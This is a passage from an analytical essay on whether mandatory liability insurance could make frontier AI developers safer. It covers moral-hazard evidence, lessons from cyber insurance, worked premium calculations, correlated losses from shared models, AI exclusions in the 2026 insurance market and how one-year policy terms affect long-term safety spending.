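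Compulsory insurance offers a better test, since it reaches people who would not have chosen to buy it. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who studied car insurance, liability laws and traffic deaths, found strong evidence of moral hazard. This weakens the case for mandates, because motor insurers have plentiful data and long practice at adjusting premiums. Other studies compare US states that have no-fault systems, which compensate people hurt in crashes regardless of blame, to states that rely on lawsuits. They found no conclusive evidence that no-fault systems lead to more accidents. Trout infers that insurers control moral hazard about equally well whether they cover people's own injuries or their liability to others, but the finding would also fit insurers controlling it equally badly in both cases.

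Insurers seem better able to change behaviour when they can observe it closely. The clearest evidence in Trout's review is Jin and Vasserman (2021), a study of US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer still. But these drivers volunteered, and a mandate would also cover the sort of people who would have refused. Speed and hard braking are also easy to record and obviously connected to crashes, whereas nobody has found an equally simple measure of the risk that a developer will lose control of a model.

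Pollution insurance resembles AI liability insurance more closely, because the insured party is a firm and the victims are outsiders. Trout reads the research as showing that insurance does little good against frequent, minor pollution. He sees at best a weak benefit in two studies on China, one by Chen and colleagues (2022), which reported new evidence of moral hazard in pollution liability insurance, and one by Shi and colleagues (2023). For larger accidents, he finds a net regulatory effect, citing evidence that includes Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), who examined whether private insurance with risk-based premiums reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks.

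Trout attributes the contrast to the size of the loss, since insurers make more effort when a single claim could be very large. Fuel tanks don't fit that explanation well, because a leak beneath a filling station can be costly but is a local accident, far smaller than a meltdown. The insurer's ability to observe the risk may matter more. An underwriter can find out how old a tank is, what it is made of and whether it has a leak detector, and can set the premium accordingly. If that is why the insurance worked, the result supports insuring frontier AI less strongly than Trout suggests.

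Boomhower (2019) studied bankruptcy, insurance and environmental risk among drilling companies. Trout cites the study as evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care and that an insurance requirement can reduce the problem. It is among the most direct support he offers for a mandate, but it concerns poor companies, while the largest AI developers are very rich.

Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020) also found in the laboratory that insurance reduced people's care less when a loss was very unlikely than when it was fairly common. Trout suggests that people may not pay attention to very unlikely losses even without insurance. If so, insuring developers against catastrophe would make them only slightly less careful, because they were already taking little care to prevent it.

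Insurers that sell liability cover to companies have a less encouraging record. Baker and Griffith (2006) found that insurers of company directors often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct. Talesh (2015) studied insurance against claims by employees, such as discrimination suits, and found that insurers mostly coached employers in how to avoid being sued and put much less effort into making workplaces fairer.

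### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the precedent that people in this debate argue about most. Schwarcz, who co-wrote the 2022 article, returns to it with the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Their account begins in 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Once people learned that companies had lost their data, they sued. By 2015 an average breached company was spending $1.07m on legal costs, compared with $170,000 on notifying the people affected, and insurers had started to sell cover for those bills.

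Officials hoped that insurers would do more than pay. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make the market grow. Insurers would see from their claims which defences worked, offer discounts to firms that installed them, and update the requirements every year, much faster than a government agency could. The market did grow. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put it at $16.5bn in the US alone and expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. (Abraham, who doubts that insurers make good regulators, evidently does not doubt that they can sell the product.)

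Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance never delivered the expected safety benefits. Insurers mostly judged a company's security by sending it a long questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts, or that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, so companies that spent more on security saw little or no reduction. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their assessments light. An insurer that insisted on a thorough technical examination risked losing the customer to one that required only a questionnaire.

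Cyber insurers also had patchy data because companies hid many incidents. The threat kept changing too, since attackers switched tactics as their targets improved their defences. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

After a breach, the insurer typically supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Anything the investigators write down might reach the people suing the company, so the lawyer may not want them to record which safeguards were missing or share what they found. Trout, who is on the other side of the argument, confirms that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from telling the breached company itself what they found. This secrecy lowers the damages the insurer has to pay, but it leaves the company less able to prevent the next breach. It also damages the insurer's own records,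 because the claims files that were supposed to show which defences work often omit which defences the company had.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to return with AI, and most to get worse. Companies have little reason to publicise their AI failures. If an attacker used an AI system to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer might never know. Testing a model takes expertise that most insurers lack, and specialists have not agreed on which safeguards work. Crashes by self-driving cars, however, are visible and fairly common, so Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may learn to price them well. For most other AI systems, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests in advance, though they concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties.

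Not everyone accepts this account of cyber insurance. A commentary in Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. According to a CSIS report, companies' security in practice depended on what underwriters required, yet the market matured without any way to verify that security. Both can be true, because firms may well have adopted the measures listed on insurers' forms without anyone checking how well they had done so. To learn whether the insurance reduced harm, researchers would need to compare breaches at similar firms with and without it.

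Trout is more convincing when he argues that insurers charged enough overall. He gives 40% to 60% as a typical target for the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused about $60m of insured losses and NotPetya about $3bn, yet the industry's loss ratio for cyber cover was only 32.4%. Among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% had claims greater than their premiums between 2015 and 2017. The 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which caused insured losses of between $400m and $1.5bn, does not seem to have raised premiums much.

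These figures show that the business was profitable but, as Trout acknowledges, not that safer customers paid less. Part of the profit came from exclusions and low limits on catastrophic losses. A ratio of 32.4% also suggests overcharging by his own standard. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when the shift to remote work opened up new weaknesses, but the pandemic can't explain the part of the ransomware surge that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019. Insurers also haven't yet faced the worst case. One estimate from 2023 put the insured loss from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe in the US at $30bn, ten times the cost of NotPetya.

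### Whether crude prices still help

Trout replies that insurers can do some good even if they can't tell one firm's precautions from another's. Premiums based on size and sector still rise as a company deploys its systems more widely, so they discourage it from expanding too far or too fast. He counts this as a real gain because he believes competition pushes AI companies to do too much as well as to take too little care.

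Suppose a company runs AI agents at 100 client sites. Each site causes $100,000 of expected harm a year, or $50,000 if the company installs a safeguard that costs $20,000. Before these costs, every site earns more than $70,000 a year, but 20 earn less than $100,000. A company that expects to pay for the harm itself will install the safeguard, but a judgment-proof company won't.

Now the law requires full insurance, and insurers charge a flat $100,000 per site because they can't tell who has the safeguard. Neither company has a financial reason to install it, and both close the 20 sites that no longer cover their costs.

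| | Sites | Expected harm per site | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company, uninsured | 100 | $50,000 | $5m |
| Judgment-proof company, uninsured | 100 | $100,000 | $10m |
| Either company, flat premium | 80 | $100,000 | $8m |
| Either company, safeguard required and verified | 100 | $50,000 | $5m |

Crude pricing makes a judgment-proof company safer but a careful company more dangerous, even though the careful company shrinks. Trout's reply therefore succeeds only to the extent that developers already take too little care. They plausibly do for catastrophes that would bankrupt them, but this is less plausible for everyday harms that a rich developer would expect to pay for and that would also lose it customers.

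The last row shows why Trout considers conditions so important. An insurer that requires the safeguard achieves as much as the careful company did, and has to verify only one fact at each site. He points out that cyber insurers have agreed on a few basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Some have also begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, through partnerships with cloud providers, instead of relying on an annual form. Scanning is a fair answer to the complaint about questionnaires, although it reveals more about open ports and missing updates than about the judgment of the people who run the network.

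Insurers may not know which safeguards to require as conditions of coverage, a problem the example avoids by assuming that everyone knows the safeguard works. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know which safeguards work even for ordinary computer security. If insurers required the wrong AI safeguard, every developer would pay for it and few would have a reason to look for a better one. Conditions seem most useful for precautions whose value is already clear, such as restricting access to a model's weights. They are much less useful for controlling kinds of models that nobody has built yet.

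### Why strict liability leaves less for the lawyers

An insurer can reduce what it pays in claims by preventing harm or by making it harder for victims to win. Which saves more money depends partly on the liability rule. Negligence cases depend on whether the company was careless, so an incriminating memo can decide a case, and the insurer can save a lot of money if no such memo exists. Under strict liability, such evidence matters much less.

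Suppose a model has a 2% yearly chance of causing an accident that would cost its victims $50m, so the expected harm is $1m a year. The insurer can spend $100,000 on either lawyers who keep damaging findings out of the record or a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of an accident to 1.5%. Under negligence, victims would win 60% of the time, and the lawyers could reduce that to 40%. Under strict liability, victims would win 90% of the time, and the lawyers could reduce that only to 87%.

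| Insurer's expected yearly saving on claims | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| From the lawyers | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| From the safeguard | $150,000 | $225,000 |

The safeguard prevents $250,000 of expected harm a year under either rule and the lawyers prevent none, but under negligence the insurer does better by hiring the lawyers. The example slightly understates the insurer's incentive to fund the safeguard under negligence, because a good safeguard also helps a company show in court that it was careful. But a certificate or a long safety manual might impress the court just as much without making the model safer.

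Trout offers workers' compensation as a historical example. In the 1910s US states made employers liable for injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. The timing suggests insurers may have helped, but machinery, labour law and the kinds of work people did also changed a great deal over that period, so we can't tell from the figure how much insurers contributed.

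A no-fault rule for AI catastrophes would leave some legal ambiguity, although Trout claims it would remove it altogether. Victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm. A defense lawyer could argue that an attacker who used the model would have succeeded without it, or that the harm was too small to count as a catastrophe under the law. As Schwarcz and Wolff observe, it may be impossible to establish what part an AI system played in an incident, and a company's internal logs could be the best evidence. Even under a no-fault rule, an insurer would have a reason to keep those logs out of court.

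*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that applying strict liability to businesses broadly would duplicate a lot of insurance. A patient whose health insurer already pays for an injury would also pay, through higher prices, for the AI company's liability cover. Victims as a group could be worse off even if accidents became rarer. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, which people's own policies often exclude.

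Disclosure rules address the hiding of evidence more directly. Trout believes that breach notification laws pushed cyber insurers back towards preventing harm by making incidents harder to hide. Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all welcome California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

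## How insurers price rare, very large losses, and how much AI cover they sell

When an insurer covers a rare disaster, most of the premium pays for the capital behind the policy, and very little pays for expected losses. A developer could therefore become much safer and still see hardly any change in its premium, even if the insurer knew exactly what the developer had done.

### What goes into the premium

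The premium for a catastrophe policy covers the expected loss (the chance of a claim multiplied by its size), the insurer's expenses and the capital charge. Insurers that doubt their estimate of the risk also add an amount called an ambiguity loading.

Trout wants frontier developers to carry liability insurance with a limit of at least $2bn. If a policy with a $2bn limit has a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that uses up the whole limit, and no chance of a smaller claim, the expected annual loss is $10m. The insurer also needs $2bn available in case the disaster happens. It can keep the money in safe bonds, but the investors who provided it could lose everything, so they want more than bonds pay. If they want an extra 8% a year, the capital charge is $160m. The premium is then $170m, or 8.5% of the limit, before expenses and any ambiguity loading.

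If the developer adopts a safeguard that halves the chance of disaster, the expected loss falls by $5m. The insurer still needs the $2bn, because a disaster would lead to just as large a claim. The premium falls to $165m, a discount of about 3%.

| Yearly chance of a full claim | Expected loss | Capital charge | Premium before expenses | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $5m | $160m | $165m | 8.25% |
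| 0.5% | $10m | $160m | $170m | 8.5% |
| 1% | $20m | $160m | $180m | 9% |
| 2.5% | $50m | $160m | $210m | 10.5% |

A developer with a 2.5% chance of disaster is ten times as dangerous as one with a 0.25% chance, but pays only 27% more for insurance. The price can also mislead outsiders, because anyone who mistook the 8.5% rate for the insurer's estimate of the odds would expect a disaster about every 12 years instead of every 200.

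The example assumes that the insurer holds the full $2bn however unlikely the claim is. Solvency rules that require insurers to withstand only a once-in-200-years loss might let it hold less if the annual chance of the claim fell below 0.5%, and the discount could then be large. But an insurer with no other business would then be unable to pay the full claim, and lawmakers who wanted victims to be sure of compensation would be unlikely to allow that.

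Insurers that compete for customers can't offer a discount much bigger than $5m without selling below cost. A mutual that covered the whole industry could, if its members agreed to charge careless developers more than their cover cost and careful developers less. Under a mandate, nobody could leave for a cheaper rival. This is an argument for the single insurer that Trout prefers, as long as the members who would pay more can't block the plan.

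The example's 8.5% falls within the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout, but so would many other combinations of risk and capital cost. A price of 10% could cover a 5% yearly chance of disaster if investors want an extra 5%, but only a 0.5% chance if they want an extra 9.5%. The quotes were also for much smaller limits, and insurers would probably charge a higher rate for $2bn of cover, if they sold it at all.

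### Spreading the capital over several risks

Suppose the insurer sells ten $2bn policies, each covering a different, unrelated disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. The chance of two or more happening in the same year is only about 0.1%. The insurer could therefore back all ten policies with the same $2bn and still meet a once-in-200-years standard.

Each policy now bears a tenth of the capital charge, or $16m, and the premium falls from $170m to $26m. The safeguard still saves the developer $5m, but this is now 19% of the premium instead of 3%. Diversification makes the saving easier to notice but no larger, so a developer that turned down a $200m safeguard before would turn it down again.

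No insurer could find ten unconnected frontier developers, since there are only a few and they build their models in similar ways. A large reinsurer can spread its risk in a similar way by covering AI alongside hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year as an AI disaster. This works best if AI is a small part of what the reinsurer covers, so insurers usually share a very large policy, each covering one layer of the loss. Insurers call the stack of layers a tower.

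### Estimating a loss that has never happened

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies, waiting for claims and expanding as their figures improve. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI agents. The length of task that agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, so it would grow about eightfold during a one-year policy. By the time an insurer had enough claims to analyse, the claims would involve systems that few people still used.

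Insurers can instead start from a scenario, a specific account of how a disaster might happen, and break it into its causes. Suppose attackers use a developer's model to help them shut down a power grid. With invented numbers, an underwriter might estimate:

- a 20% chance in a given year that a capable group tries to use the model for such an attack
- a 25% chance that the model's safeguards fail to stop the group
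- a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds
- a 50% chance that a court makes the developer pay $2bn or more

Multiplying these gives 0.5%, the chance in the pricing example. A causal model like this is more useful than a single guess because the insurer can check parts of it. If testers found that attackers got past the safeguards half as often as the underwriter thought, the estimate would fall to 0.25%.

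However, testers can't measure the rest of the chain. The number of groups that will try depends on criminals and foreign governments, and judges decide whether the developer has to pay. The insurer must rely on experts for these estimates, and their errors multiply from step to step. The chance of a full claim would be 8% if the true value at every step were double the estimate, and about 0.03% if it were half.

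The total will also be too low if the insurer leaves out the scenario that eventually happens. To catch missing scenarios, Carpenter and colleagues propose in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Separating the two jobs should make the writers less inclined to drop a disaster merely because it seems improbable. Trout suggests that a mandate could require insurers, perhaps together with the government, to search systematically for new threats.

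### Charging for doubt

An insurer whose experts disagree this much may not want to base its premium on their best guess. Suppose they put the chance of a full $2bn claim between 0.1% and 2%, with a best guess of 0.5%, and the insurer prices for 2%. This adds an ambiguity loading of $30m to the expected loss of $10m. The premium rises from $170m to $200m, which is 10% of the limit.

The loading changes what the developer gains by being careful. If a safeguard halves the best guess of the chance of a loss, but the experts still can't rule out a 2% chance, the developer gets no discount. If new test results persuade the experts that the chance is at most 1%, the premium falls by $20m, even if the developer has done nothing to make the model safer.

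Insurers in this position would reward developers more for evidence than for safety. This could still do some good, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and have few other reasons to share what they know. But a developer would want to run the tests it expected to pass, so the insurer would need to choose the tests.

### Whether insurers have priced rare disasters well

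The most encouraging evidence that insurers can price rare, very large losses comes from nuclear power. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 report for the US government had estimated one in every 20,000 such years. A 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

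The insurers may deserve slightly less credit than this suggests. Most of the premium for a rare disaster is the capital charge, so a study that inferred insurers' risk estimates from premiums without removing the whole charge would overstate those estimates. Because reactors turned out to be more dangerous than the government had thought, the error would also make the insurers seem more accurate than they were.

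Trout also judges insurers by their loss ratios, treating a ratio below 40% as a sign of overcharging. This test works poorly for very rare losses. In the $2bn example, the insurer would pay out only about 6% of its premiums over the long run, although it charges no more than its capital costs. In 199 years out of 200 it would pay nothing, however badly it had priced the risk.

### What insurers foresaw about pandemics

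COVID-19 affected several kinds of insurance at once, and insurers had prepared for it in some of them but not in others.

Before COVID-19, life insurers had used data on past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths a pandemic might cause. European solvency rules also require them to account for pandemics when calculating how much capital to hold. Trout finds that life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. It was a relatively mild test, though, because most of those who died were old, and older people generally carry less life insurance.

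Business interruption insurance replaces the income a company loses when it has to close. Insurers lost heavily on it because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and broken supply chains. Many thought they had excluded pandemics, but their wording was unclear and courts ruled against them.

Trout concludes that insurers are competent at pricing "known unknowns", risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, but fail badly at "unknown unknowns", risks that never occurred to them. He adds that governments and other businesses did not foresee the lockdowns either.

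Before the pandemic, everyone in the insurance industry knew that pandemics happen. Life insurers had worked out how one would lead to claims on their policies, but business interruption insurers hadn't. Similarly, insurers have all heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, but an insurer whose ordinary business policies never mention AI may not have worked out which of those policies would have to pay.

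Underwriters may overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is wide, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

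An insurer that foresees a risk may still choose not to cover it. If business interruption insurers had thought harder about pandemics, many would have written clearer exclusions, which would have saved them a lot of money and still left restaurants without cover for the lockdowns.

### When many customers use the same model

Insurers can sell ordinary cover cheaply because most policyholders won't have a claim in the same year. That assumption fails if many of them depend on the same faulty AI model.

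Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $1m claim. The insurer expects to pay $10m a year whether or not the claims are connected, but how much it might pay in a very bad year depends on how they are connected. The table compares unrelated claims with claims that arise when a shared model fails. For the shared models, it assumes that each has a 1% yearly chance of failing and that every company using a failed model has a claim.

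| | Unrelated claims | Three models, each used by a third of the companies | One model used by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Once-in-200-years loss | $19m | $333m | $1bn |
| Capital charge at 8% | $1.5m | $27m | $80m |
| Premium per company, before expenses | about $11,500 | about $36,700 | $90,000 |

Each company's risk is the same in all three columns, but it pays almost eight times as much if everyone depends on one model. The insurer can't solve this by finding more customers, because adding another 1,000 companies that used the same model would double its worst loss.

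The middle column is closest to the current market, which three model providers dominate. Actual failures would be less uniform than in the example, because the same fault might ruin one customer and hardly affect another that has a person check the model's work. A provider may also be able to fix its model within days.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He was much more worried about a fault in a widely used model that led to claims from thousands of companies.

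Trout and colleagues think companies using AI agents could buy policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and catastrophe modelling. For now, they advise insurers to exclude risks that could produce too many claims at once, such as the failure of an outside model provider. This would cover a company for its own agents' mistakes but not for the failure most likely to affect all its competitors too.

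If only the developer were liable, as in Trout's 2024 plan, the connected claims would all fall on one policy. An insurer that sold the developer a $2bn policy would know the most it could lose, whereas an insurer with thousands of deployers as customers may not know how many of them rely on the same model. But the disaster would be just as expensive, and the developer or its victims would bear any losses above $2bn.

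### What insurers sell in late 2026

The standard exclusions that US insurers have been able to use since January come from Verisk, a company whose Insurance Services Office writes policy wording for much of the industry. They are optional, and apply to general liability insurance, the basic policy that businesses buy against claims from outsiders. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists three of them by their form numbers:

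- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the policy still covers physical harm.
- CG 35 08 applies to liability for a company's products and completed work.

Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report.

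Some insurers have drafted broader wording of their own. AI Central reports that WR Berkley asked state regulators to let it exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might include a claim over a product with a minor AI feature. AIG and Great American also asked to exclude AI-related claims. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion yet but wanted the option for later.

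Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The filings show that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but not how many policies exclude it. An insurer may have to file the same clause in every state and may then leave it unused, as AIG has. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, treats the exclusions as already in force and reports that no admitted product replaces the lost cover. An admitted product is one that an insurer sells under a state's licensing rules and usually its control of prices and wording.

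Companies may still have some cover under other policies. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, points out that insurance against employees' claims may pay if an AI hiring tool discriminates, and that a cyber policy may pay if a failed AI system interrupts a business. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers currently cover is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers can't properly price a risk they haven't identified, so most of this cover does little to reward careful companies.

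Brokers have begun to resist the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would cause more disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer insisted on the exclusion. Marsh negotiates for buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but as the world's largest insurance broker it can move a lot of business to other insurers.

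Meanwhile, a few insurers have started to sell policies written specifically for AI:

- Munich Re covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50m.
- HSB, which belongs to Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March. One of its examples is a chatbot that writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance, which then causes water damage.
- QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the policyholder can show that it follows the Act's governance rules.

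HSB's policy seems to replace at least some of the cover that the exclusions remove, so Rosanes may overstate the gap for small firms.

Specialist policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the policyholder can't explain. That exclusion would be a particular problem for a frontier developer, because nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular answer. Developers also replace their models often, so a policy for one named model might soon cover a model that hardly anyone uses.

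These products mostly cover ordinary business losses. Developers can buy very little cover against a catastrophe. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He would like to sell such cover, so he has reason to stress the demand, but his view of the supply fits what other insurers told Trout.

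### What the largest developers have

OpenAI had obtained only about $300m of insurance for new AI risks by 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself. Insurers feared "nuclear verdicts", which are unusually large jury awards of damages.

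Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, applying to sell shares to the public for the first time. The filing had to warn investors about anything that might seriously harm the business. National Law Review quotes its warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

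Companies have a legal incentive to make such warnings gloomy, because investors can sue over a risk they failed to mention. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks fill nearly a third of the filing. The warning would be weak evidence of a shortage on its own, but it carries more weight because insurers and brokers, who sell and arrange cover, describe the same shortage.

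The same filing shows that Anthropic, a leading developer, had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's largest limit for errors by AI models | $50m |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, 2025 | about $300m |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, 2025 | $1.5bn |
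| Trout's proposed minimum limit | $2bn |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7bn |

Anthropic can't spend all of this on victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. Most of this will presumably fall due over several years, and Anthropic expects to pay it partly from future revenue. After a disaster, customers might leave, reducing that revenue at the same time as victims sued.

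### Money for victims or an outside inspector

If Anthropic caused $20bn of harm, it could pay all of it from its own funds, so a $2bn policy would save the company money without giving victims anything extra. If it caused $500bn of harm, victims could get at most about $132bn from its cash and short-term investments, and the policy would add around 1.5% to that.

The policy would help victims somewhat more if the company went bankrupt. They would probably have to share its assets with suppliers and lenders, while the insurer's $2bn would be reserved for people the company had harmed. Even then, $2bn would cover only 0.4% of a $500bn loss. Insurance would matter much more to the victims of a small developer, but small developers would also find the premium hardest to afford.

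A mandate would mainly give the largest developers an outside inspector. Insurers already sell them policies partly on this basis. The Hindustan Times reports that a policy can reassure regulators and investors even if it covers far less than the possible loss, because an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to bear some of it. Insurers often test how frequently a system makes mistakes before covering it.

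A small policy gives an insurer little reason to investigate the risk of a rare disaster. With a $50m limit and a 0.5% yearly chance of a full claim, the expected loss is $250,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay one engineer. With a $2bn limit and the same odds, the expected loss is $10m a year, and halving the chance of disaster would save the insurer an average of $5m a year. That could pay for a modest team of inspectors, but not for a serious research programme.

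An insurer might spend more than this if it feared losing all of its capital. It could also make the developer pay for tests as a condition of cover, at little cost to itself. But somebody would still have to choose testers willing to report bad news, and the insurer's small expected loss would limit its financial interest in choosing them well.

Insurers could also use policies that developers already hold. Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives who are personally sued over how they run a company. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who belongs to a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this cover when staff had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. Executives would then have a strong personal reason to fix the problems their staff reported, but also a reason to discourage staff from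 reporting them.

In the pricing example, $160m of the $170m premium pays investors to keep the capital ready. A developer with more than $100bn could hold that capital itself at much lower cost, and a law that required only an outside inspection would avoid the $160m. For that money, the developer gets an inspector that would lose $2bn if it missed the danger. The case for insuring the richest developers therefore depends on whether the potential loss makes the inspector much more careful, which is doubtful when a claim is so unlikely.

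## What a one-year policy does to long-term safety spending

A $2bn policy puts the insurer's money at risk for only a year at a time. If a developer makes a careless decision in 2027 that does no harm until 2030, its 2027 insurer may lose nothing. If the developer pays in 2027 for a safeguard that starts to work in 2030, it has to hope that whoever insures it then will lower its premium.

One-year policies may discourage long-term safety spending for four reasons. Some safeguards take years to show benefits, and some claims arrive years after the conduct behind them. Insurers can raise prices or leave at each renewal, and an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival. Longer policies would ease some of these problems, but they could also remove a developer's reward for becoming safer. Researchers seem to have written little about how the length of an AI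 policy affects slow safety spending, so much of the analysis must be inferred from how the contracts work.

### A safeguard that takes three years to work

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $25m today and cuts its premium by $8m at the end of each of the next ten years. The figures are invented, but an insurer selling a $2bn policy could afford that discount if the safeguard cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.8% to 0.4%. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, the first $8m is worth $7.3m today and the last is worth $3.1m.

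If the developer can count on the discount, the ten annual savings are worth $49.2m in total, nearly twice what the safeguard costs. Now suppose each renewal brings a 10% chance of losing the discount for good, perhaps because the insurer leaves the market or a new underwriter gives the safeguard no credit. The first year's saving is still certain, but the developer has only a 39% chance of receiving the tenth. The savings are then worth $34.6m, and the developer should still buy the safeguard.

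A safeguard that takes longer to work does worse. Research on controlling a new kind of model might cost the same $25m and bring the same discount, but not lower the risk until the fourth year.

| | Value if the discount is certain | Value if it survives each renewal with 90% probability | Probability needed to cover the $25m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from year one | $49.2m | $34.6m | 79% |
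| Works from year four | $29.3m | $16.5m | 97% |

When renewal is uncertain, the quick safeguard is still worth funding, but the slower research is not. To justify the research, the developer would need to be about 97% confident of keeping the discount at every renewal, which would be hard for any insurance market to provide.

The delay alone reduces the value by $19.9m, even when the discount is certain. No change to the policy would recover that amount, because a developer that paid for all its own losses would have to wait just as long. The one-year term can explain only the further drop, from $29.3m to $16.5m.

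These figures include only the saving in premiums. They matter most to a developer with little money beyond its policy. A very rich developer also has its own assets to protect, and might pay for the research for that reason alone.

### Why a discount may not last

AI Central points out that insurers can remove AI from a policy at renewal without waiting for legislation. A developer that paid for a safeguard in 2027 could have a 2028 policy that excludes the harm the safeguard prevents. Its premium would no longer depend on that harm, so the safeguard would earn no discount. A mandate that banned such exclusions would prevent this, but an insurer could still refuse to renew the policy.

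Insurers sometimes leave a market all at once. When they withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, major construction projects froze and commercial flights stopped until the government stepped in, according to Trout and colleagues. The US market for liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. Trout concludes from research on that episode that insurers need the law to stay stable, or at least to change slowly and predictably, so that they can set prices and decide which safety measures are worth paying for. Courts have barely begun to decide who is liable for what AI systems do, so insurers have little of that stability now.

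Prices also move in cycles unrelated to any one customer's safety. In a "soft" market, insurers compete for business, so they charge less and require few precautions. In a "hard" market, cover is scarce, and insurers can charge more and insist on precautions. Trout and colleagues think that cyber insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier if reinsurers and industry bodies had backed them with minimum standards while the market was soft. The cycle also makes a safety discount harder to predict, and a careful developer gains little advantage when careless ones can get cheap cover too.

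A longer contract would bind the insurer to its terms for longer, but insurers have good reasons to avoid one. At the current pace, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone would grow about 500-fold over a three-year policy. An insurer that could not reprice during that time would charge a great deal more or exclude risks it could not foresee, and it could still decline to renew when the policy ended.

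### How a longer contract can weaken the incentive

Insurers also use renewal to lower the price for customers that have become safer, so postponing it can delay that reward. Bourlès studied this in *Prevention incentives in long-term insurance contracts* with a two-period model. Everyone starts with the same risk, and anyone can improve their chance of being low-risk in the second period by making an effort in the first. The insurer offers a single contract that sets the premiums for both periods.

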